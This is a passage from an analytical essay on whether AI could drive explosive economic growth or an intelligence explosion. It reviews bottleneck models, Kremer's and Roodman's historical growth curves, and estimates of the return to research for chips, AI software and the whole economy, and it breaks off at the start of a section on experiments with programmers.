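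In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. In the version published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he adds that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive.

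Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about the article, stresses that he accepts very rapid gains in AI's abilities and still concludes that growth will be modest in the medium term. The transistor comparison supports that conclusion, but only for machines that do a narrow range of tasks. A system that could also choose the hypothesis would remove one of the bottlenecks in his example.

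Jones also warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and bring forward its dangers. Strengthening a chain requires strengthening every weak link, but breaking one link is enough to cause great damage. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### How fast the human tasks have to disappear

Davidson and colleagues' reply to the bottleneck objection depends on how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks as AI labour grows. The ceiling on research effort shows how fast this must happen for the reply to work.

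Let *h* be the share of research tasks that only people can do. If AI labour is unlimited and all the human researchers concentrate on those tasks, research effort reaches

(1 / *h*)^(1 / (1 − σ))

times what the same people would achieve without machines. For research effort to keep growing in proportion to AI labour, this ceiling has to rise at least as fast as AI labour does. Taking growth rates of both gives

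rate at which *h* shrinks ≥ (1 − σ) × growth rate of AI labour

With an elasticity of one half, the human share has to shrink by half a percent for each one percent rise in AI labour, so a hundredfold rise requires the share to fall to a tenth of what it was. The table compares this with a case in which machines never learn any more tasks. An effort of one is what the human researchers would achieve alone.

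| AI labour (human labour = 1) | Effort if half the tasks stay human | Human share if it shrinks as required | Effort in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 5% | 87 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 0.5% | 8,100 |

The ten-thousandfold rise in AI labour only doubles research effort if half the tasks stay human, but raises it about four thousand times if machines keep learning new tasks. With a lower elasticity, machines have to take over more of the tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, a hundredfold rise in AI labour has to cut the human share of tasks to a twenty-fifth.

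This is harder than it may seem, because in the model, moving from 95 to 99.5 percent automation is as big a step as moving from 50 to 95 percent. The later step may well include the tasks that are hardest to automate, such as judging whether an unexpected result is real. On the other hand, AI labour also becomes more capable, and the same advances that make it cheaper might enable it to do new tasks.

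### More AI labour and more capable AI

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes efficiency, the amount of research labour that a given stock of chips can supply, from capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. The standard idea production function combines everyone's work into one total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably considers this implausible.

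With a fixed number of human researchers and chips, cheaper AI labour alone cannot keep progress speeding up, because the tasks still done by humans eventually hold it back (second column of the table). More capable AI alone cannot do so either, because the same chips then have to cover more tasks. If AI labour stays at ten times human labour, total research effort rises to only eleven times the human level, even when machines can do every task.

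A self-sustaining acceleration therefore has to meet two conditions. Let *r* be the return to research, with technology measured by efficiency, and let *m* be the percentage by which the human share of tasks shrinks when efficiency improves by one percent. The conditions are

*r* > 1

*r* × *m* / (1 − σ) > 1

The left side of the second line is the return in terms of capability, meaning the percentage by which the ceiling on research effort eventually rises for each extra percent of research. With *r* at 1.2 and σ at one half, *m* has to be above 0.42. If *r* is below one, no value of *m* is enough. If both conditions hold, growth explodes even though machines never do every task before the explosion, because they only have to keep closing the gap.

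Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, of the longest software and research tasks that AI can complete half the time. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and the maximum length has doubled every four to seven months. He combines these measurements with an assumption about how many research tasks are very long and estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

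Both central estimates are above one, but the estimate for efficiency is only just above it. In simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random, a self-sustaining acceleration occurs 49 percent of the time, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. Acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

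In Tadepalli's model, unlike in Jones and Tonetti's work, the human tasks are probably not the main obstacle. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of 0.61. If the elasticity fell to 0.3 and his other estimates stayed the same, the return for capability would drop from 3.45 to about 1.9, which is still above one. The estimate is less secure than this suggests, because it assumes that progress on METR's tasks carries over to research in general and that the very longest research tasks follow the same statistical pattern as shorter ones.

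The 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion either, because the model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed to train new systems and run experiments. If experiments need a fixed amount of computing power, progress could stall even when both conditions hold.

### Automating the rest of the economy

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, covers a broader set of obstacles to explosive economic growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. They examine nine objections, including regulation, slow automation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, and people's preference for goods and services made by other people. They mainly object that critics rarely put numbers on these limits. A shortage of land or energy, for example, would rule out explosive growth only if it came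 before growth had accelerated very far.

They take regulation more seriously, but think that preventing explosive growth for long would require lasting cooperation between countries. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and advise against being confident either way.

Erdil and Besiroglu also quantify the argument that AI workers could multiply fast enough to make growth explosive without better technology. They suppose that AI can do the work of an average American worker, and that an economy can reinvest its output in more AI workers as well as in other capital. They put the cost of one such worker at about 15,000 dollars, based on estimates of the brain's computing power and the price of chips. At that price, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the economy saves more than about 20 percent of its output, a common rate in rich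 countries.

Jones and Tonetti's weak links do not contradict this result, because the calculation starts with an AI that can already replace the average worker in every kind of job. No human tasks remain to hold it back. The two approaches differ on how long it will take to develop such an AI. The review came out in 2023, before Jones and Tonetti made their estimates, so it could not address them.

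Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that broad automation of the economy matters more than automated research. The models above give their view some support. With an elasticity of one half, perfectly automating a third of the economy's work raises output by 50 percent immediately, while perfectly automating a third of research eventually improves technology by only about 14 percent. Trammell and Korinek reached a similar conclusion from the low return to research in the economy as a whole.

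The argument is weaker for AI software, where the return to research may be above one. In medicine or materials, broad automation could supply the labour to build instruments, prepare samples and look after patients. But it would not shorten the five-year wait to see whether a patient stays well for that long, unless researchers found a quicker way to test the treatment.

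## The long record of population, research and growth

The models discussed so far assume that more researchers make more discoveries. Until very recently all researchers were people, so if the assumption is right, invention should have sped up as the population grew. The historical record allows a rough test of this prediction.

### Kremer's test

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) builds a model on two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention takes no more work to make when more people use it, so twice as many people should make technology grow twice as fast. The second, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that population grows whenever there is food to spare, so better technology leads to more people and leaves incomes roughly where they were. If land earns a third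 of output, technology that is 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people.

Together these give

population growth rate = *k* × population

where *k* is a fixed number. A population that doubles also doubles its growth rate, so growth is explosive.

Kremer compared this with estimates of world population over the past million years. In his main regression, each additional billion people is associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year. The last column of the table uses only this relationship.

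| Start of period | World population | Growth per year | Growth by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The rule does well for a single number applied to a million years, although its estimates are several times too low for the earliest humans and too high by 1980.

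This correlation could also have arisen if technology sped up by itself and population followed. Kremer answers that if population had no effect on technology, each doubling of technology would have to multiply its growth rate by eight to match the historical record. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

In the model, the population that matters is everyone in contact with one another, though for most of history that group is hard to determine. The model therefore doesn't imply that populous countries should be rich. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich because it can use what people elsewhere have invented.

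### Regions that the sea cut off

At the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. The regions started with similar technology, and the larger ones had room for more people. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time Columbus restored contact.

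| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and could no longer make the bone tools their ancestors had used. On nearby Flinders Island, which is smaller still, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24.

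This is suggestive, but four or five cases are weak evidence. A larger landmass also has more climates and more plants and animals to domesticate, and the comparison can't separate these advantages from the effect of having more people. The model also fits the order of the landmasses better than the sizes of the gaps between them. To match the density of the Old World, Kremer needs a value of *k* about six times the one in his regression, and the model then gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, a sixth of the estimated density.

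### One accelerating curve, or a few jumps

Once people began to grow richer as well as more numerous, population became a poor measure of technology, and later authors used world output instead. DeLong (1998) combined long-run population figures with estimates of income per person. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth rates in his data rise roughly in line with the size of the economy. This adds less to Kremer's result than it seems to, because income per person barely changed before 1800, so for most of history the output series is the population series multiplied by a near-constant.

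In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson used a modified version of the same data to argue that history has had three periods of steady exponential growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
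| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's curve missed the data by 1.7 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But his curve had more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. If the next jump were as large as the earlier ones, world output would double about every two weeks. A later version of the paper gives a doubling time of days. Hanson gives several possible dates for the jump, including 2067 and 2075, but one of his methods gives 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000.

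Hanson's forecast is very fragile because it rests on two past transitions, and part of it has already proved wrong. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. In his preferred model, this was the middle of a slow transition to a doubling time of 6.3 years, so growth should have kept speeding up. Instead, world output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His model includes random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward into later growth. Starting from the 2019 level of output, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. In the model, the chance that growth never explodes is practically zero. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's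 model of economic growth*, by his colleague Tom Davidson, translates this into a more usable forecast of an even chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

To see where the fit fails, Roodman also repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to a given date and compared its forecast with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least nine in ten of the simulated paths, so growth sped up more sharply in the nineteenth century than a smooth curve allows. All four data points since 1990 were lower than forecast.

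The recent shortfall in growth matters most for the date at which output would become infinite. On Roodman's curve, ignoring the shocks, an economy that is 1 percent larger grows about 0.56 percent faster. By the formula for the date, 1 / (*e* × *g*), a date of 2047 then requires growth of about 6.4 percent a year in 2019. Actual growth had averaged 3.7 percent since 2000, which with the same exponent puts the date at about 2067. By 2026 the curve requires 8.5 percent, and growth of about 3 percent puts the date in the 2080s. The date would stay fixed if the world were still on a hyperbolic path, but it has moved back by decades in a few years.

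Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did an earlier, cruder version of this exercise in 1960. They fitted a similar curve to population and announced, presumably as a joke, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. As of October 2026, the population is a little over eight billion.

Roodman does not think such failures make the curve worthless. Standard growth models produce such a curve if an economy can invest in technology and labour as well as machines. In his example, one generation doubles both its technology and its other inputs, so output rises fourfold. The next generation has four times as much to invest and triples both, so output rises ninefold. He takes the infinity as a sign that this kind of growth is unstable, and it need not end in abundance. The technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*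 (Roodman 2020), adds natural resources that the economy can use up, and the explosion can then turn into a collapse.

### How much of the record is guesswork

Ben Garfinkel, the main critic of this literature, reports in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off change fits the data at least as well.

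A fairly small error in one population estimate could make slowing growth look like acceleration. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 and by 0.061 percent a year from then until 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was 50 percent larger than the table's estimate, the two rates become 0.042 and 0.034 percent. An error of that size is entirely possible. Kremer argues that random errors would bias his test against the model, because an estimate that is too low makes the following period's growth look too high. He is right about random errors, but his argument doesn't apply if whoever filled the gaps in the data already had a smooth curve in mind. He considers this unlikely because the compilers of his main source believed in sudden jumps.

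A long reply under Garfinkel's post accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but denies that this favours a series of jumps in growth. It argues that three separate exponentials have more adjustable parameters than one curve, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. It also argues that the idea of distinct revolutions is partly folklore, and that the only period with decent data, from 1500 onwards, shows growth rising over centuries, which three exponentials fit very badly. This is a good reply for the period up to about 1950, but slow growth since then is hard to reconcile with the single curve.

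Garfinkel also questions the model, which may no longer produce explosive growth if one of its parameters is estimated from more recent data. With Jones's equation for research in place of Kremer's simpler one, population growth keeps accelerating only if the return to research, *r*, is larger than land's share of income. Kremer's figures imply a return of two, because he compares productivity growth of 2 percent a year with population growth of 1 percent. The usual modern estimate of 0.32 compares productivity with research effort, which has grown much faster than population. That estimate falls just short if land's share is a third, but is easily large enough if the share is a tenth.

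Population plays a smaller part in other explanations of the Industrial Revolution. Secure property and patents may have drawn more people into invention, and coal supplied energy without taking up farmland. In 1800 China had about 330 million people and Europe about 180 million, yet Britain industrialized first. Kremer allows that institutions may explain most differences in research output between countries and over short periods, and writes that the effect of population shows only over very long periods, when such differences average out. His result is therefore decent evidence that population matters over millennia, but poor evidence about how much suddenly adding researchers would achieve in twenty years.

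Whether past growth followed a smooth curve or a few jumps matters less to the outlook than the length of the dispute suggests. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that the period since the Industrial Revolution is by far the shortest and fastest in either account, and that if a new growth mode began then, another might follow. But a jump needs a cause, and someone who thinks coal or patents caused the last one has no reason to expect another on schedule, whereas the smooth curve at least has a mechanism.

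### Falling birth rates and the broken loop

That mechanism depended on births. In Kremer's model, technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, because people can raise only so many children. Incomes then rise until the demographic transition sets in, after which higher output no longer leads to more people. The world population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

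Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this to reconcile two facts that seem to conflict. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Yet income per person in the richest economies has grown by a steady 2 percent a year since about 1900. Davidson dates the break in the loop to around 1880. He argues that AI that could replace human labour very effectively in both production and research would restore the loop, and that growth should then, by default, accelerate as it did before.

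Davidson concludes that growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and he also considers stagnation highly plausible. The economists in the survey he cites expected income per person to grow about 2.1 percent a year and gave very fast growth almost no chance, though the survey had no question about advanced AI.

The analogy with the past is imperfect. An additional person in the year 1000 could plough, build, raise children and try out a new tool, so population growth enlarged the whole economy without leaving some tasks short of workers. AI would restore the same loop only if it could do nearly everything, which the bottleneck models give reason to doubt. If it could, the loop would run much faster than before, because human population has never grown by much more than 2 percent a year and factories can increase the supply of chips far faster than that.

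Tamay Besiroglu makes a similar case in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. He argues that output growth in rich economies supports the theory because it has settled at about 3 percent, near the growth rate of their populations. Most of those populations grow by less than 1 percent, though, so the match is loose and something else must have supplied much of the growth.

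### Growth that cannot last

Charles Jones has tried to identify what that was. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), he divides the roughly 2 percent annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s into five parts:

- about 0.7 points from a rising share of people doing research
- about 0.5 from more schooling
- about 0.3 from better use of talent, as women and Black Americans entered professions that had excluded them
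- about 0.2 from a larger share of the population having jobs
- about 0.3 from growth in the number of people

Only population growth can continue indefinitely, since shares of the population and years at school have upper limits. By this accounting, more than four fifths of recent growth came from sources that must eventually run out, though they may last for decades. China and India, for example, could still train many more researchers. The estimate depends on Jones's value of about a third for the return to research, and on his assumption that ideas get harder to find across the whole economy.

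Population growth, the remaining source, may run out as well. In 2024 the United Nations projected that world population would rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall. Growth until the peak would average less than 0.4 percent a year. With a return of 0.32 and a constant share of people in research, that would sustain technological growth of only about 0.12 percent a year.

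In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones works out what happens after such a peak. If population keeps shrinking, living standards approach a ceiling rather than rising indefinitely at a slower rate, while the number of people who enjoy them falls. Under the equation used earlier, with λ equal to one, if technology is growing by 1.3 percent a year when the number of researchers starts to fall by 0.5 percent a year, technology eventually levels off at roughly twice its level at that point. Growth could resume if birth rates recovered, but Jones shows that a society that waits too long may not return to growth even with the best policies.

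This changes the baseline for arrival dates. Without automated research, a technology that needs another century of progress at today's pace could take several centuries, and might never arrive. Even a modest contribution from machines would then make it arrive much sooner, although growth would look no faster than it does now.

### Signs of an approaching singularity

If machines were about to replace people as the source of growth, economic statistics might show early signs of it. William Nordhaus looked for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. In his model, growth takes off if computing can easily replace other inputs. If it can, then as computers get cheaper, spending should shift towards them, capital's share of income should rise, and productivity growth should accelerate.

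Most of Nordhaus's tests for a takeoff came out negative. Productivity growth, for instance, had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both risen, but so slowly that he put any takeoff about a century away or more. Jones and Tonetti report a fall in computing's share of business income, which also counts against an early takeoff.

These tests describe the past better than they warn of faster growth. Hyperbolic growth looks ordinary for much of the time before it takes off, and a new sector can go unnoticed in national statistics until late. The reply to Garfinkel describes a hypothetical automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. If it doubles every two years, it adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth when it makes up 1 percent of output, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. About seven years later,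 it makes up a tenth of the economy and adds four points.

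## Measurements of what extra research effort yields

The historical record is a poor guide to what a sudden increase in research would achieve, so the models rely instead on the return to research, *r*. Economists estimate *r* by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the effort to improve it has grown.

The values of *r* in use in 2026 differ widely between fields. Davidson and colleagues take *r* to be about 5 for computer chips, about 1 for AI software and 0.32 for the economy as a whole. If research effort were permanently ten times higher, technology would eventually be 10^*r* times as good as it would be otherwise. That is about twice as good in the whole economy, ten times in AI software and, if physics allowed it, a hundred thousand times in chips.

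### Counting researchers and results

The whole-economy figure goes back to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. In Romer's model, research productivity stays constant.

For the American economy, Bloom, Jones and colleagues measure output by TFP growth. They measure effort by dividing the national accounts' figure for investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. That investment is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. In the 2017 working-paper version, effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity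 therefore fell by a factor of 41.

Research productivity could fall across the whole economy and still be constant within each product line, as it is in the rival growth models. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation for single technologies, using measures of output closer to the technology itself.

| Field | Measure of output | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
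| Computer chips | Transistors on a chip | 6.8% |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Yields | About 5% |
| Cancer and heart disease | Lower mortality | About 5% |
| American companies | Company accounts | About 10% |
| Whole economy | TFP | 5.1% |

It now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of a chip as it did in the early 1970s. The company data are weaker than the rest, as Bloom and colleagues say, but they cover far more of the economy. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the companies sampled.

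### From falling productivity to a return

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for crops or medicine, yet chips have by far the highest return. The industry needed many more researchers each decade, but chip density grew much faster than research effort did. Density grew by a steady 35 percent or so a year. Research productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year, and because density growth was steady, effort must have risen at the same rate. In steady growth, the return *r* is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort, which for chips is 35 / 6.8, or about 5.

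Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, make the same calculation for the American economy. Between 1948 and 2014, total factor productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues use a variant of the method and get 0.32.

The division is accurate only if the count of researchers is accurate. Bloom and colleagues considered a case study on the falling price of light but dropped it because they could not add up all the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The return of five for chips has the same weakness if the chip industry also relied on research in fields such as optics or chemistry.

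Division also assumes that technology and effort have both grown steadily for a long time. In a new field, ten people might make rapid progress for ten years without anyone joining them. Effort has not grown, so division gives an infinite return, even though the field may just have had many easy ideas left.

### Chess programs and other software

For AI software, the estimates fall both above and below one, the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test new versions on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measure Stockfish's technology by how little computing it needs to play at a given strength, and research effort by the number of tests completed each day.

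Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fit the whole idea production function to 255 measurements and get a return of 0.83, about a third of the simpler estimate. They also estimate that λ, the exponent for working in parallel, is about 0.39. At that value, running ten times as many tests would at first make progress only about 2.5 times faster.

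The estimates for four other kinds of software rely on just one figure for the average rate of improvement and measure research effort by the number of people who published papers.

| Software | Estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
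| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Because there is so little data, the last four estimates depend heavily on Erdil and colleagues' prior assumptions. The computer vision estimate is almost the same as the result of simple division, but that is weak confirmation because they assumed from the start that steady growth in both series was typical. Only the chess estimate is a real test of the method, and it is the only estimate below one, though the difference is not statistically significant.

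### Estimates for AI laboratories

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimates bear more directly on AI companies. Tadepalli's table of published results in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists their central estimates as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09).

These figures would change the conclusion about software. Under Davidson and colleagues' condition, a return of one puts fully automated software research on the boundary of explosive growth. With a return of 1.26, growth would become explosive once machines did about 80 percent of software research, and with 1.89, once they did a little over half. An intelligence explosion could then happen without any contribution from chip factories or the wider economy, provided that nothing else held the research back.

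Tadepalli's own figure of 1.07, which has the same structure, shows most clearly how far to trust such estimates. He divides the logarithm of the yearly growth in AI efficiency (about 2.5-fold, or 0.92) by the logarithm of the yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold, or 0.86), and both growth figures are doubtful.

Tadepalli's efficiency figure pools four estimates. The one that best matches what he needs comes from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who estimated how quickly the computing power needed for a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has fallen. They used the prices of openly available models and excluded improvements in hardware. Using their figure alone would raise the return from 1.07 to 1.36, but it covers few models and a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on the cost of training. The return would be about 0.5 at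 the bottom of his pooled range and about 2.3 at the top.

The staff figure leaves out the computing power that laboratories use for experiments, which is also research effort. If computing power counts for half of all effort and has grown fourfold a year, then total effort has grown about threefold a year, and the return falls from 1.07 to 0.82. Anyone who estimates *r* from headcount alone credits researchers with progress that their computers may have made possible.

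### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

The role of experiments matters even more once machines do the research. In an acceleration driven by software alone, AI labour multiplies while the stock of chips stays the same. The extra labour might make up for scarce computing power if it goes into designing better experiments and choosing among them more carefully. Or each idea might still need a test that uses a lot of computing power, however much thought went into it.

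Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and employees at AI companies. They used 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more computing power per employee. The elasticity is two if the company uses four times as much computing power per employee when relative wages double, and zero if it doesn't change the mix.

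Treating raw computing power as the input gives an elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff of 2.58. As computing became much cheaper relative to staff, companies used far more of it per person, which suggests that each can easily replace the other. If so, a return above one is enough for a software explosion.

Their alternative specification assumes that research needs experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models have grown so much that the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though computing itself has become cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra AI labour would add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grew. More efficient algorithms would not help either, because they make the experiments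 and the largest models cheaper in the same proportion.

Whitfill and Wu consider a software explosion implausible if the elasticity is below one, because it would require progress to accelerate even with a fixed team of human researchers. If the elasticity is exactly one and computing power counts for half of research effort, their condition for an explosion is a return above two. None of the central estimates given above for AI software is that high.

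Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption most weakens the specification with large experiments, because it fixes the number of such experiments in advance. The regression also controls for training computing, so the price term can explain only changes in headcount, and an estimate near zero is not very surprising.

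The more optimistic estimate, 2.58, is also less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu report similar findings from all their robustness checks, but the elasticity drops to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculate the price of computing differently. A better answer would require knowing how well small experiments predict what works in large models, and whether AI will become better than people at making those predictions.

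### Gains that depend on scale

Estimates of *r* for software usually treat algorithmic efficiency as one number, which assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing at every problem size. Erdil and colleagues point out that some methods save much more on large problems than on small ones.

Suppose an old method takes *n*² steps on a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 1,000 × *n*. The two are equally fast on a problem of size 1,000, but the new method is a thousand times faster on a problem of size one million. A laboratory that adopted the new method early and worked up to problems of size one million as its computing power grew would record a thousandfold gain in efficiency without discovering anything more. The gain would stop growing if the laboratory's computing power stopped growing.

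Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress has so far depended on continued growth in computing power. They warn that a lack of electricity, capital or economic growth could slow the expansion of computing power, and cite Gundlach and colleagues on the possibility that a shortage of computing power for training would hold AI back. If much of the measured progress in AI software depended on growing computing power, the estimates above overstate what researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

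Measuring progress at a fixed, small size leaves out the effect of scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to train a system to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This is almost exactly Tadepalli's pooled figure. So not all progress needs larger computers, though laboratories may have found some of these improvements only through experiments on much larger models.

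### Doubts about the economy-wide figure

The estimate of 0.32 for the whole economy has more data behind it, but it is less certain than its wide use suggests. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the idea production function to Bloom and colleagues' figures for the United States, they got a similar return of about 0.25. But they could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues count it, had no effect on TFP. If that were true, automating research would not speed up technological progress.

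The test is weak because effort and TFP both rose fairly smoothly for almost seventy years. Their correlation is 0.974, so the 66 yearly observations carry about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones would. The test would probably miss a real effect, and it is hard to believe that research contributes nothing to productivity. But given this result, evidence for an effect has to come from elsewhere. The chess data offer a little, since Erdil and colleagues find a statistically significant effect of testing on progress there.

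Other critics say that Bloom and colleagues' conclusions change under reasonable alternative measures of effort, especially for chips. TFP is also a doubtful measure, because it depends on what economists assume about the contributions of labour and capital. Erdil and colleagues give the example of China after 1978, where one estimate puts TFP growth at 3.6 percent a year and another near zero. American figures are less disputed, but some of the measured growth may come from moving workers and capital to better uses rather than from new technology.

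These problems could easily double or halve the whole-economy return, but it would still be well below one. An error of the same size could move the software estimates across that threshold.

### Applying human numbers to machines

Almost all these estimates come from research done by people, and some of what they measure may apply only to people. Ekerdt and Wu (2023) argue that dividing research spending by wages may not fully correct for the lower productivity of the last people to join a growing profession. If so, Bloom and colleagues' count overstates how much research effort grew and understates what extra effort yields.

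The correction may be large. The estimate of about 3/5 mentioned earlier, which removes this selection effect, implies that effective effort grew only about half as fast as the number of researchers. If falling ability explains the whole difference, researchers' average productivity fell by about 2 percent a year, or about three quarters over seventy years. That is a lot to attribute to selection, but even a smaller decline would matter, because the average ability of machines need not fall as more are added.

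The effect of automating research depends partly on why research productivity has fallen. Bloom and colleagues attribute the fall to ideas becoming harder to find, a difficulty that machines would share. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a blog post about their paper, disputes this. If the cause is instead how people train, hire and fund researchers, much of the problem might disappear once machines do the research.

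The Stockfish estimate is an exception because it measures effort by the number of tests that computers ran. It may therefore be a better guide to automated research than estimates that count people, at least where a machine can check quickly and cheaply whether an idea works. Its low λ suggests that a huge number of parallel attempts can bring much less than a proportional gain.

AI companies could replace much of this guesswork with data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing in their labs, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

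## Controlled experiments on AI assistance and AI agents in research

Outsiders can measure part of what AI contributes to research without AI companies' internal data. They can give people the same tasks with and without AI, or give an agent (an AI system that independently plans and carries out many steps) a research problem and ask experts to judge the result. Newer models have replaced most of those tested so far, so the dates of these experiments matter almost as much as the results.

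### Programmers with and without AI

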